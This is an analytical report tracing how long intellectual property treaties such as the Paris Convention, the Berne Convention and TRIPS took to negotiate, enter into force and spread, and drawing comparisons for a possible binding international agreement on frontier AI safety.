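# How long intellectual property treaties took, and what that suggests for binding AI safety agreements

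## What is being compared, and how a treaty's speed is measured

Intellectual property (IP) treaties are agreements in which states promise to protect one another's inventions, brands, designs and creative works. The first major one was the Paris Convention of 1883. The most far-reaching is the 1994 Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which the poorest countries still do not have to apply in full. Many governments and researchers, and some AI companies, now want international rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Nobody can say with confidence how long a binding agreement of that kind would take. The IP record covers about 150 years of attempts by states to agree on rules for technology, some quick, more of them slow, and several unsuccessful.

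### Patents, trademarks and copyright

The basic definitions here follow *What is intellectual property?* (2020), published by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for intellectual property. A patent, which an inventor has to apply for, lets the inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for 20 years. In return, the inventor has to publish how the invention works, and anyone may use it once the patent runs out. The invention must be useful, new, and not obvious to a person with average knowledge of the field. A trademark is a sign, such as a name or a logo, that distinguishes one firm's goods from another's, and the owner can keep renewing it while using it. Copyright covers the way an author expresses something, such as the text of a novel or the code of a program, but not the ideas in it. An author gets copyright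 without registering the work.

Intellectual property rights are valid only in the jurisdiction where the owner registered or otherwise acquired them, as Taubman, Wager and Watal explain in *A Handbook on the WTO TRIPS Agreement*. A firm that patents a machine in one country can keep copies out of that country, but it has no claim against a factory abroad that copies the machine and sells it there. The usual economic argument for IP is that it is hard to stop others from using a creation, and one person's use takes nothing away from another's, so without legal rights too few people would pay to create things. If the rights end at the border, the same problem arises abroad.

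In the nineteenth century, an inventor could in principle apply for a patent in every country, but doing so was very difficult, according to *A Brief History of the International IP Regime*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. National requirements differed. Inventions also had to be new, and once one country published an application, other countries no longer regarded the invention as new. The inventor therefore had to apply almost everywhere at the same time. No government could solve this alone, because no government can grant rights on another's territory. This led to interest in treaties, though not from every state, since a country that invents little and copies a lot has good reasons to leave foreign inventors unprotected.

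### From proposal to compliance

A treaty begins as a proposal. In September 2026, for example, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that states should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). Formal talks follow only if enough states agree on a mandate, which is a decision to negotiate and a description of what the talks may cover. Mandates can be vague. After trade ministers gave one for TRIPS in September 1986, negotiators spent most of their time until April 1989 discussing whether it covered IP rights in general or only their trade-related aspects, according to Taubman and colleagues.

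If the talks succeed, the states adopt a text, which fixes the wording. WIPO's glossary of treaty terms, based largely on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, describes this step and the ones after it. A conference adopts a treaty by two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Adoption does not bind any state, and signature usually does not either. By signing, a state shows that it is willing to continue the process and takes on an obligation not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It consents to be bound when it ratifies, and the gap between signature and ratification gives its government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws.

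Entry into force is the date the treaty starts to bind the states that have ratified it. Most multilateral treaties require a fixed number of ratifications first. Some also require ratification by certain kinds of states, or add a waiting period. States that come later usually join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Compliance follows, and requires each state to write the rules into its law and make its offices, courts and customs service apply them.

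A treaty can stall at any stage. Negotiators finished the Havana Charter, which would have created an International Trade Organization, in March 1948, but the US Senate never ratified it and it never entered into force (McRae 2021, *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*). A treaty on the layout of computer chips, adopted in Washington in 1989, was still not in force when the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers TRIPS, described it in *Intellectual property*, an introduction for general readers. Its rules eventually reached many countries because the TRIPS negotiators used them as the basis for their chapter on chip layouts.

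### Three measures of time

There are at least three reasonable ways to measure how long a treaty took. Negotiation time is the number of years from the formal start of talks to the adoption of the text. Entry time runs from adoption to entry into force. Coverage time runs from entry into force until the treaty binds the states that matter most and those states apply its rules.

Take an invented treaty on the safety of cable cars, in a world where three countries build nearly all of them.

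| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | A government proposes the treaty |
| 2003 | States agree on a mandate and open talks |
| 2007 | A conference adopts the text |
| 2010 | The twentieth state ratifies and the treaty enters into force; one of the three builders is among the twenty |
| 2016 | The second builder accedes and applies the rules |
| 2021 | The third builder, which ratified in 2012 but negotiated a long phase-in, begins to apply the rules |

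Negotiation time is four years, entry time three and coverage time eleven. A diplomat who sat through the talks could say the treaty took four years, and a lawyer who wanted to know when it became law would say seven. Someone who rides the third builder's cable cars waited eighteen years for coverage from the start of talks, or twenty-one from the proposal.

Among real treaties, too, one that enters into force quickly can take many years to apply in full. States concluded the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets an inventor file one international application, in 1970. It entered into force in 1978, so its entry time was eight years. Ministers signed the agreement containing TRIPS in April 1994, and it entered into force less than nine months later, on 1 January 1995. But countries had longer to apply it. According to the WTO, developed countries had one more year to bring their laws into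 line, developing countries had five and the least-developed had eleven. Later extensions mean that the least-developed countries do not have to apply TRIPS in full until 2034, according to CSIS.

Measuring a treaty's speed requires judgment about when to start the count and which states matter most. TRIPS took nearly eight years to negotiate if the count begins with the 1986 mandate, and five if it begins in April 1989, when ministers gave the negotiators a full mandate. Comoros negotiated for 17 years to join the WTO, according to The New Arab's *Comoros becomes 165th member of the World Trade Organisation*, but counting the time until every small economy joined would tell us very little about whether TRIPS worked. For patents, the important states are those with large markets or with industries able to copy patented products. For frontier AI, they include at least the states where the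 leading developers work, chiefly the United States and China.

Framework conventions further complicate measuring negotiation time, because they set out principles and institutions but leave most specific duties to later agreements, called protocols. For example, the 1987 Montreal Protocol added substantive obligations to the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. If states took up Singapore's idea, they might adopt a framework fairly soon and still have no specific duty for any AI developer. The fairer end point for negotiation time would then be the first protocol containing such duties.

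### Binding rules, and how states come to accept them

A binding agreement is a text that creates obligations under international law. The parties must be states or international organisations, and they must intend to create legal rights and duties. The title does not determine whether a text is binding. WIPO gives the example of the 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong, which is a treaty, while the 1992 Rio Declaration only states aspirations.

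A company's promise is therefore not a binding agreement, however serious it is. The French presidency published one such pledge in November 2026, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth. Governments also sign non-binding texts. Finland and Norway led a joint statement in September 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asks for binding international oversight but is not itself a binding agreement.

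Two kinds of obligation recur in IP treaties. National treatment is the duty to give foreigners the same protection as one's own citizens. Minimum standards are levels of protection that every party must write into its own law. Suppose a country grants no patents on medicines. Under national treatment alone, it can refuse them to foreign drug companies too. Under minimum standards such as those in TRIPS, it must offer patents of at least 20 years in almost all fields of technology, including medicines.

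Trade linkage and forum shifting are two ways to get reluctant states to accept such duties. Trade linkage makes trade benefits or penalties depend on what a state accepts in another field. For example, a country's access to a foreign market for its textiles may depend on its patent law. Forum shifting moves a negotiation to another body whose rules or membership favour the state that moves it. The most important such move in IP was from WIPO to the trade system.

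### WIPO, the GATT and the WTO

WIPO dates its founding to 1967 and has 194 member states. It administers more than 25 IP treaties, runs the international filing systems for patents, trademarks and designs, and hosts negotiations on new treaties. A state can belong to WIPO without joining most of the treaties it administers.

Negotiators completed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty for lowering tariffs and ending discrimination in trade, in less than a year. They meant it as a stopgap until the Havana Charter entered into force. The Charter never did, so the GATT remained provisional for 47 years, while its membership grew from 23 parties to 128. It had hardly any institutions of its own, but it did have a sanction. McRae describes how the parties acting together could allow one of them to suspend trade concessions to another that had damaged its benefits under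 the agreement. WIPO has no comparable power.

The WTO took over from the GATT in 1995. Its 166 members account for more than 95% of world trade, according to the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department. A University of Warwick summary points out two relevant changes. Under the GATT, a country could refuse to follow rules that conflicted with its older domestic laws, but the WTO ended that exemption. WTO members must also accept the agreements as a package, including the system for settling disputes, so a country that wants the tariff cuts has to accept TRIPS as well.

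### What a binding AI safety commitment could contain

The mildest version would require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, under rules that governments set. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing in the September 2026 statement, along with a possible international oversight body. A treaty could add incident reporting, a duty to tell a public authority when a model has caused serious harm or got around its safeguards. Each state could put both duties into its own law and enforce them against its own companies, much as it does with minimum standards in IP.

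Limits on training would go further. Most such proposals cap the computation a developer may use to train a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys several, including one that combines caps with licences and registries for AI chips, and another for an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. One of the strictest proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would prohibit large-scale training, send inspectors to check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, and restrict some research, because better algorithms could make models more capable even under a cap. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. The plan would start with transparency measures and reach the full agreement in stages.

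It is not clear how much of this anyone could check today. The 2026 survey concludes that the international proposals depend on tools that do not yet exist in a form good enough for governance, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. The law scholars Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more optimistic and argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Both may be right, because auditing a company that cooperates is a different task from finding out what a rival state is doing in a data centre it wants to keep secret.

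An AI agreement would also become outdated faster than an intellectual property treaty. In a Newsweek opinion article, *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) expects that any standard agreed now would need review within a year or two. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, was last substantially revised in 1971.

### Why IP, of all things

Arms control is the more obvious source of lessons about dangerous technology, but this report uses IP because its treaties divide states much as frontier AI does. In IP, a few rich states hold most of the technology, their companies have a great deal of money at stake, and most other states are users. Critics of TRIPS have complained since its beginnings that it moves wealth from countries that import technology to countries that export it. Similar complaints have started about frontier AI. Balakrishnan told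 the UN that a lasting approach must give every state a stake, not only those with "the most advanced models, the deepest pockets" or the most weapons.

The plainest difference is that IP treaties protect the income of the companies that own the technology, while an AI safety treaty would restrain the companies that develop it. IP owners therefore had a financial reason to lobby for their treaties. Some AI developers say they want restraints too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies agree on common capability limits and stay below them until they can better understand and monitor their models. But such limits would also apply to the companies asking for them, and would cost them money.

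## 1873–1967: the Paris Convention and its slow spread

The Paris Convention for the Protection of Industrial Property covers patents, trademarks and industrial designs ("industrial property" is the older name for IP other than copyright). Governments needed a little over two years of formal talks to agree on it and less than sixteen more months to bring it into force, but India did not join until 1998.

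### From Vienna to Paris

The treaty grew out of a dispute over the world exhibition that Austria was preparing for 1873 in Vienna. American manufacturers did not want to show their machines there, because visitors could copy them and public display could rule out a later patent. According to *The 1883 Paris Convention and the Impossible Unification of Industrial Property* (Galvez-Behar, 2020), the United States refused to take part because Austria gave foreign exhibitors too little protection. The Austrian authorities took steps to reassure them and accepted an American suggestion to also hold a congress on patents.

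At the time, it was unclear whether patents would survive. Many free traders thought of them as monopolies, and the Netherlands had abolished its patent law in 1869. Yet some opponents of patents wanted an international agreement, because a manufacturer in a country with patents had to pay for inventions that a competitor in a country without them could use for free. Governments could remove that disadvantage by abolishing patents everywhere or by granting them everywhere. Robert Macfie, a Liverpool sugar refiner who favoured abolition, proposed a "Patent Union" in 1862 that would have standardised national laws and bought out every patent after three years.

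The Vienna congress strongly supported patents, partly because supporters of patents were running it. The industrialist Werner von Siemens was its vice-president and his brother William chaired the meetings. Delegates recommended that patent offices examine inventions before granting a patent, and that governments be able to issue compulsory licences, which let someone else use an invention even if the owner objects. They proposed much less on international cooperation, asking for equal treatment of foreigners and passing a brief resolution in favour of an understanding between states.

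France had sent nobody to the Vienna congress. In September 1878 it held its own congress in Paris, with almost 490 members, only 77 of them foreign. France granted patents without examining them and left the courts to annul the bad ones. The Austrian delegate had warned that there could be no international agreement unless France and Belgium accepted examination, which the Vienna congress had recommended, but the French majority voted it down. As a compromise, the congress agreed that applicants would receive a confidential opinion, which they could ignore. It also rejected compulsory licences. By the end it had passed sixty resolutions, and it was fairly clear that the industrial countries did not agree on what a patent system should look like.

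Some pairs of states already had conventions protecting each other's inventors and manufacturers. The 1878 congress treated these as established and asked governments to extend them to their colonies. But the eleven countries that eventually signed in Paris would have needed 55 bilateral conventions to cover every pair.

### The French draft and the two-year wait

After the congress, the French trade minister asked the follow-up commission to drop every point on which national laws differed. The diplomat Charles Jagerschmidt wrote a draft of about fifteen articles, which France put to a diplomatic conference in November 1880. The draft left open whether offices should examine inventions, whether governments could issue compulsory licences, and whether an owner had to "work" a patent, meaning use it in local production. On 20 November the delegates of twenty states, including the United States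 and Great Britain, agreed to the draft.

Their governments took longer. The Chambre des Représentants' *Convention pour la protection de la propriété industrielle* records how Belgium's foreign minister, Frère-Orban, explained the delay when he asked parliament to approve the treaty. Belgium had accepted the draft without reservation, but other participants had not, and two years of contacts did not persuade them all. France and Belgium then thought it worth calling a second conference, in case amendments could win over more states.

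That conference opened on 6 March 1883. Nine states were ready to sign, and the delegates discussed only a final protocol to avoid delaying the signing. On 20 March, eleven states signed: Belgium, Brazil, France, Guatemala, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, El Salvador, Serbia, Spain and Switzerland. According to Frère-Orban, nineteen states had attended. Some of the others postponed their decision, and some were waiting for their parliaments to pass new IP laws. Germany and Austria-Hungary stayed away. Waiting for unanimity had therefore achieved little, and the eleven chose to form a small union rather than have none.

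The treaty gave the signatories a year to exchange ratifications and was to take effect within a month of the exchange. They must have missed the deadline, because the earliest accession date in WIPO's list of parties, *Paris Convention for the Protection of Industrial Property* (2023), is 7 July 1884. Great Britain, which had been reforming its own patent law, became a party that day.

### What the members promised

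The convention's main promise was national treatment, which meant that each member gave citizens of the other members the same rights and court remedies as its own citizens, provided they followed the same formalities. The members extended this to people from countries outside the union who lived or had a business in a member state.

The second promise was the right of priority, which dealt with inventors' need to apply almost everywhere at once. An inventor who filed in Brussels on 1 March 1885, for example, had six months to file in the other member countries, and their patent offices had to treat those applications as if they had also arrived on 1 March. If a competitor published the same idea in April, or filed for it in Paris in May, the inventor's claim was still good. The period was three months for trademarks and designs, and both periods were a month longer for countries overseas.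 The only exception was for people who had begun using the invention during the six months.

The convention also set a few common rules. Members had to accept a trademark in the form in which its owner had registered it at home, unless it was contrary to morality or public order. They had to protect trade names without registration and let trademark owners have counterfeit goods seized at the border. They also had to give temporary protection to inventions shown at official international exhibitions, which addressed the American complaint of ten years earlier. Each member had to set up an industrial property office, and together they paid for a small international bureau in Berne, whose annual budget could not exceed an average of 2,000 francs per member.

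The Convention did not require states to grant patents, or specify what a patent should cover or how long it should last. *The First Hundred Years of the Paris Convention* (Bogsch, 1983) considers one remedy, reciprocity, under which a country with 20-year patents could give inventors from a country with seven-year patents only seven years. Later conferences discussed reciprocity several times and always rejected it. Arpad Bogsch, then WIPO's director general, gives two reasons. Reciprocity puts no pressure on a country that is content with weak protection for its own citizens, and it would have required every patent office and court to know the law of every other member.

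Since no member had to grant patents, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Serbia could all sign without having a patent law. Switzerland adopted one after joining, but the Netherlands still had none at the start of the twentieth century. All three could comply with national treatment on patents because they gave patents to neither foreigners nor their own citizens. The Dutch benefited from this arrangement, since their inventors could get patents in France on the same terms as French inventors while the Netherlands granted none in return.

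It also required little change from the countries on the other side. France, Belgium and Great Britain had granted patents to foreigners since at least the 1850s, so they already did most of what national treatment required. The main new element was the priority right, which helped inventors everywhere without forcing any government to change its mind about patents. Frère-Orban told the Belgian parliament that the negotiators had kept to general principles because complete uniformity was hardly possible at once. He expected later conferences to add more.

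### Six revisions that nobody opposed

The Convention provided for periodic revisions, but the first two attempts failed. No member ratified the texts from the Rome conference. The Madrid conference produced two optional agreements, one on trademarks and one on false labels of origin, but its changes to the Convention never took effect. The six later conferences produced revisions that did take effect.

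| Conference | Adopted | In force | Some of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 1886 | Never | – |
| Madrid | 1890–91 | Never | – |
| Brussels | 1900 | 1902 | Priority period for patents doubles to twelve months; losing a patent in one country no longer affects it in another |
| Washington | 1911 | 1913 | National treatment extends to unfair competition, labels of origin and utility models, a simpler kind of patent |
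| The Hague | 1925 | 1928 | First rules on abuse of patents; owners get three months' grace for late fees |
| London | 1934 | 1938 | The exception for people who use an invention during the priority period ends; inventors can insist on being named |
| Lisbon | 1958 | 1962 | Service marks come under the Convention; the grace period rises to six months |
| Stockholm | 1967 | 1970 | Inventors' certificates, the Soviet alternative to patents, can give priority; WIPO takes over preparing revisions |

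Each revision took between two and four years to enter into force, which is quick for a treaty. But the changes were modest, partly because the members practised unanimity. This was a custom that no article of the Convention required, and in 1958 the members wrote it into the conference's rules of procedure. In 1967 a revision passed only if no member voted against it in the final vote, so a single government could block it.

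The clearest loss was a procedure for settling disputes, which delegates considered at The Hague, in London and in Lisbon but failed to adopt each time. The Stockholm conference finally accepted a clause that let one member take another to the International Court of Justice, but only by letting any state opt out. Bogsch counted seventeen states that had opted out by March 1983, including the Soviet Union and Brazil. For more than 80 years, the Convention had no procedure a member could use against another it believed was breaking the rules.

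How much the unanimity rule limited the earlier conferences is harder to tell, since governments rarely propose what they expect another to veto, but the drafting gives some idea. The Brussels conference needed two sessions, three years apart, and produced a short list of amendments. It also let members cancel a patent that the owner was not working, though only after three years. The Washington conference widened the range of subjects but set no length for a patent. The Lisbon conference adopted a rule protecting owners against imports made abroad with a patented process, but it applied only in countries whose own law already gave such protection against goods made at home. Other states did not have to add it.

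The rules on unused patents changed in the same gradual way. The 1883 text let each country require owners to work their patents under its own law. From 1925 the conferences turned to compulsory licences, and by 1958 a state could cancel a patent for abuse only if a compulsory licence had failed to stop it, and could begin proceedings only two years after granting the first such licence. Owners had gained a good deal, but it had taken them 75 years. (Unanimity itself became a subject of dispute when the next revision began in 1980.)

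A revision bound only the members that ratified it, and many took years to do so. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Union Convention of Paris of 20 March 1883* shows that the London text of 1934 took effect for Belgium in 1939, for Canada in 1951 and for Australia in June 1958, the year the Lisbon conference adopted its successor. New Zealand did not accept the substantive rules of the 1967 text until March 2019, and WIPO's list shows the Dominican Republic as still a party only to the 1925 version. Bogsch found four versions of the main rules in use in 1983. He needed several pages to work out which one applied between which countries, and in some cases he could only guess.

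### Who joined, and who left

The larger countries joined over more than a century. All the dates below come from WIPO's list.

| Country | Became a party | Years after entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 7 July 1884 | 0 |
| United States | 30 May 1887 | 3 |
| Japan | 15 July 1899 | 15 |
| Germany | 1 May 1903 | 19 |
| Soviet Union | 1 July 1965 | 81 |
| China | 19 March 1985 | 101 |
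| India | 7 December 1998 | 114 |

For a manufacturer around 1900, the important countries were probably Great Britain, France, the United States and Germany, and the Convention took 19 years to cover all four. Including the Soviet Union raises that to 81 years. Measuring the whole treaty by when India joined, in 1998, seems unreasonable because the Convention was working well for most inventors long before then. By 1983 it had 92 members, and those countries had granted about 90% of the world's patents in 1981.

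Japan joined the Convention partly under British pressure. Its first patent law, of 1885, excluded foreigners, and the bureau in Berne worried that Japanese firms were taking the best foreign inventions without paying. Great Britain used negotiations over a new trade treaty, signed in 1894, to obtain protection for its nationals and to bring Japan into the union. This was an early example of tying intellectual property to trade, nearly a century before TRIPS.

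Colonies had even less choice. At the Madrid conference, French and British delegates defeated a proposal that could have given colonies a vote. The Washington text then allowed members to bring in their colonies and protectorates by declaration, and to take them out again. Great Britain had told the Brussels conference in 1900 that its membership covered only Great Britain and Ireland. India was outside the union under British rule and stayed out for another half century after independence. It had a patent system during that time and granted 1,289 patents in 1981.

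The Soviet Union joined after several visits by George Bodenhausen, who headed the international bureau from 1963. Soviet inventors mostly received certificates, which came with a payment and let domestic enterprises use the invention freely. Two years after the Soviet accession, the Stockholm conference let applicants claim priority from such certificates, as long as the country also let them choose a patent. The members thus adapted the Convention at least slightly to the Soviet system. China had to adapt to the Convention instead. It had no patents in 1983, and it joined in 1985.

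Four countries left the Paris Convention. Ecuador was a member from 1884 to 1886, El Salvador from 1884 to 1887, Guatemala from 1884 to 1895, and Laos from 1963 to 1968. A government could leave easily by giving notice, and its obligations ended a year later. All four countries, including Ecuador after 113 years away, rejoined between 1994 and 1999, while TRIPS was making the main Paris rules part of trade law.

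### The American century outside Berne

Copyright followed a similar path at first. In 1886, ten states signed the Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works, which entered into force the following year. Like the Paris Convention, it rests on national treatment. The United States joined the Paris Convention within three years of its entry into force, but did not join the Berne Convention until 1 March 1989, more than 101 years after it entered into force.

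The Berne Convention was more demanding, and from 1908 it ruled out formalities as a condition of protection. American law required formalities, such as printing a copyright notice on each copy, so Congress would have had to rewrite it to join. In 1952, governments adopted a second treaty under UNESCO, the Universal Copyright Convention, and for decades the world had two copyright systems. Bogsch thought the Berne members could have avoided the rival treaty by adjusting their own convention, but the most influential founding governments refused.

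### Speed without pressure

Negotiating the Paris Convention took two years and four months, from the conference of November 1880 to the signing in March 1883. The convention entered into force fifteen and a half months later. Counting from the Vienna congress adds about seven years to the negotiation, and the delegates spent most of that time finding out which subjects they could not agree on. Once Jagerschmidt had removed those subjects, they agreed on a draft within a few weeks.

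The Convention's thin text did much less to widen membership. The treaty did not penalize states that stayed out, and their firms could even use it if they had a factory or an office in a member country. Governments therefore tended to join when their own inventors had something to gain abroad or when a trading partner pressed them, and some took a century to do so. The modest beginning also did not lead to the stricter duties Frère-Orban had hoped for. After six successful revisions, each member could still decide how long patents should last and whether to grant them on medicines.

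## 1961–1984: developing countries and the failed revision of the Paris Convention

The Paris Convention grew from 50 members at the end of 1960 to 78 at the end of 1967, according to the accession dates Bogsch lists. Twenty of the 28 new members were African states that had become independent in 1960 or later. They had played no part in writing the Convention's rules, and together with older developing countries they soon tried to change them. Earlier revisions had slowly shifted the rules in favour of patent owners. In the 1970s developing countries asked for a revision that would have shifted them the other way, but nine years of talks ended without a text.

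### What the new members wanted

Developing countries imported most of their technology and wanted it to cost less. Their main argument was that cheap access to intellectual property would help their economies grow (Adolf 2001, *Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights and Developing Countries*). Most of their governments also saw little point in enforcing IP law, because few of their citizens owned any IP.

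In 1961 Brazil took the complaint to the United Nations, and that December the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to study how patents affected the transfer of technology to poor countries. Foreigners held most of the patents in those countries, and many of these owners did not manufacture there. Their patents brought in no factories or skills and mainly let them import their products without local competition. The economist Edith Penrose had argued in 1951 that the international patent system had grown up mainly in the interest of patent owners, and that people had neglected its costs to everyone else.

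India's Patents Act of 1970 showed how far a country could weaken patent protection on its own. It ended patents on medicines and foods themselves and allowed patents only on the processes for making them. If a Swiss company patented its method of making a drug, an Indian company could work out a different method and sell the same drug. These process patents lasted seven years at most, compared with fourteen for other inventions. After three years, anyone could get a licence to use the process, for a royalty of at most 4%.

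None of this violated the Paris Convention. India was not a member, and members were free to do much the same. Brazil had signed in 1883 and by the 1970s granted no patents on medicines. Italy began granting them only in 1978. But the Convention did limit what a government could do with a patent after granting it. If an owner did not work a patent locally, the government had to wait at least three years before issuing a compulsory licence for that reason, and the licence could not be exclusive. These rules are in Article 5A, which became the main target of the revision.

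The demand for easier licences was part of a wider programme. In 1974 the UN General Assembly called for a "New International Economic Order", which was to include a code of conduct on the transfer of technology. Governments negotiated the code from 1978 but could not agree which business practices it should restrict, and never adopted it. WIPO became a UN agency in December 1974, under an agreement that made it responsible for helping to transfer technology to developing countries.

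### The Stockholm Protocol

The first clash was over books, because the new states needed textbooks and publishers in countries such as Britain and France held the rights to many of them. In 1967 a conference in Stockholm revised the Berne Convention on copyright. According to Bogsch, this was the first revision to include special provisions for developing countries. These provisions, set out in a protocol, let a developing country restrict foreign authors' rights for ten years, and longer in some cases. The country could shorten the term of copyright, and it could let local publishers translate a book if nobody had published a translation in a national language within three years. It could also restrict protection for almost any work used only for teaching, study or research.

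Revising the Berne Convention requires unanimity, so no delegation in Stockholm had voted against the text. But authors and publishers in the rich countries, especially in Britain, campaigned against ratification. Governments could accept the administrative part of the new text without the protocol, and many did. The substantive part never entered into force.

Another conference, in Paris in 1971, replaced it with an appendix to the Berne Convention, which kept compulsory licences for translating and reprinting books but added conditions. A publisher has to wait three to seven years for a reprint licence, depending on the kind of book, must pay a normal royalty, and generally cannot export the copies. Few countries have ever used the appendix. Developing countries also gained in 1971 when governments removed a penalty in the Universal Copyright Convention for those that left the Berne Convention.

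Developing countries had gained little from the Stockholm vote because the states whose books they wanted to copy did not ratify the result. If the Paris revision had produced a new text, it would have faced the same problem.

### Five years of preparation

Preparations for revising the Paris Convention began in February 1975. Committees and working groups had held twenty sessions by June 1979, according to WIPO's *La Propriété industrielle* (1980). The countries negotiated in three blocs, and the developing countries made most of the proposals.

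| Bloc | Members | What it mainly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Developing countries | Most of Africa, Asia and Latin America | Easier compulsory licences, including exclusive ones; preferential treatment for their own nationals |
| Group D | The Soviet Union and its allies | Full recognition of inventors' certificates |
| Group B | Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand | Little change to patent owners' rights; for many members, new rules on geographical names |

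WIPO (1983) described the official aim of the revision as meeting the needs of developing countries better and fully recognising inventors' certificates. Group B countries were therefore negotiating mostly over what they would give up. Some of them had an interest in the geographical names, but they disagreed with one another about these because one country's place name could be another's established trademark.

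### Geneva, 1980: a month on the voting rule

The conference opened in Geneva on 4 February 1980 with delegations from 89 countries. They spent almost the whole session debating the voting rules. Earlier conferences had adopted revisions only if no member voted against them, and the industrial countries had good reason to want to keep that veto.

In Bogsch's account, defenders of the veto argued that it had become unwritten law because every conference had recognised it. Their opponents replied that the Paris Convention, unlike the Berne Convention, had no clause requiring unanimity, and that a majority could change a treaty that lacked one. The rules of procedure were supposed to settle whether unanimity was needed, but delegates also disagreed about whether adopting those rules required it.

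On 1 March the conference adopted a compromise without a vote. Delegates would first seek consensus on the revised text. If they failed, a two-thirds majority could adopt it, provided no more than twelve states voted against it. A text that fell short could go to a second vote at least 48 hours later and then to a third, by secret ballot. The United States objected, questioned whether the conference had properly adopted the rules, and reserved its position on the legality of any revision that passed without unanimity. The conference then had one day left to discuss the proposals themselves.

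### Nairobi, 1981: exclusive licences

The second session, in Nairobi, got to the substance. The hardest question was whether a developing country could grant an exclusive compulsory licence.

Suppose a German company holds a Kenyan patent on an irrigation pump but supplies Kenya from its factory in Germany. An ordinary compulsory licence would let a Kenyan firm make the pump too, but the German company could still import its own and, because it produces on a larger scale, could probably undercut the Kenyan firm. A Kenyan investor who expects this may never build a factory. An exclusive licence would remove that risk by barring the German company from selling its own invention in Kenya. The company would receive compensation, but many patent owners regarded losing the right to compete as close to confiscation.

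The committee in charge met fourteen times to discuss Article 5A. On its last day, according to WIPO's *La Propriété industrielle* (1981), the developing countries, Group D and most of Group B reached a deal that let developing countries grant exclusive licences under certain conditions. The United States declared that it could not accept a treaty containing that option. Australia and New Zealand were deeply disappointed that the deal did not offer the option to all countries, or at least to some outside the developing world.

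The list of participants gives some idea of who influenced the American position. Eight of the twelve members of the US delegation came from law firms or companies, including Procter & Gamble and Standard Oil. Brazil's four delegates were two diplomats and two patent office officials. American companies were therefore in a good position to explain what an exclusive licence would cost them, though this does not prove that they dictated American policy.

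One item from the 1980 agenda, protection of the Olympic symbol, did become a treaty. States adopted it in Nairobi two days before the session there opened, and it entered into force within a year.

### Geneva, 1982 and 1984: the end of the talks

In July 1982 Canada joined Australia and New Zealand in supporting a paper on Article 5A, so Group B's members were still arguing among themselves when the third session opened in Geneva that October. The session lasted almost five weeks in two parts. A committee agreed on a rule against using the official names of states as trademarks, but there was no agreement on compulsory licences. All three blocs nevertheless said they were confident of settling everything at the next session, and in early 1983 Bogsch still thought a new text was probable.

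The fourth session ran from 27 February to 23 March 1984. According to WIPO's *Industrial Property* (1984), the session set up a smaller working group on patents, with seven delegations from each bloc. The developing countries suggested some ideas, but nobody made a new formal proposal on Article 5A, and the talks on that article failed. Delegates neither adopted nor rejected the proposals on geographical names and inventors' certificates. They recommended another session "as soon as" there were "prospects for positive results" and asked for consultations to prepare it, but a fifth session was never held.

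By then the four sessions had taken about sixteen weeks, after five years of preparation. The conference never voted on a complete text, so even the rule on the names of states did not take effect.

### Why a majority was not enough

Developing countries made up somewhat more than half of the Convention's members, and Group D's votes would have brought them close to two thirds. The limit of twelve opposing votes was a bigger obstacle. The compromise of 1980 had taken the veto away from individual states, but a large bloc could still defeat a revision. In 1984, 23 Group B delegations backed a single proposal on geographical names, so the bloc could easily have found the thirteen votes it needed.

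Even if Group B had let the text through, the United States could have refused to ratify it, and a revision bound only the members that ratified it. Bogsch explains that two members with different versions generally apply the most recent one they have in common. Kenya and the United States were both bound by the 1967 text, so it would have continued to apply between them. If Kenya and Senegal had ratified the revision, Kenya could have granted an exclusive licence on a Senegalese inventor's patent, but not on an American inventor's. Developing countries would therefore have lacked the new right over the patents on which they most wanted to use it.

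Developing countries could also have left the Convention, as Laos had in 1968. A country outside it could license patents however it liked. But it would still have needed foreign companies to sell it machines and teach its engineers, and its own inventors would have lost the priority right.

The same rules protected developing countries from stronger obligations. A proposal to make every member grant patents on medicines, for example, would have needed their votes at the conference and then ratification by each of their governments. Thirteen of them could have blocked it, and any that lost the vote could have stayed with the older text. Each side could therefore keep the rules it already had, and the American government, which wanted stronger ones, later took its demands to the trade talks.

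### The Patent Cooperation Treaty

During the same years, states did agree on a new patent treaty, the Patent Cooperation Treaty. It began as a United States proposal in 1966, and states signed it in June 1970. It entered into force in January 1978, and patent offices began taking applications under it that June.

An inventor files one international application and names the countries where they may want protection. One patent office searches for earlier inventions, and WIPO publishes the application with the search report. The inventor then has time to decide which countries are worth the cost of translations and fees. In the early years, the deadline was usually 20 months after the first filing. The patent office in each chosen country then examines the application under that country's law and grants or refuses a patent.

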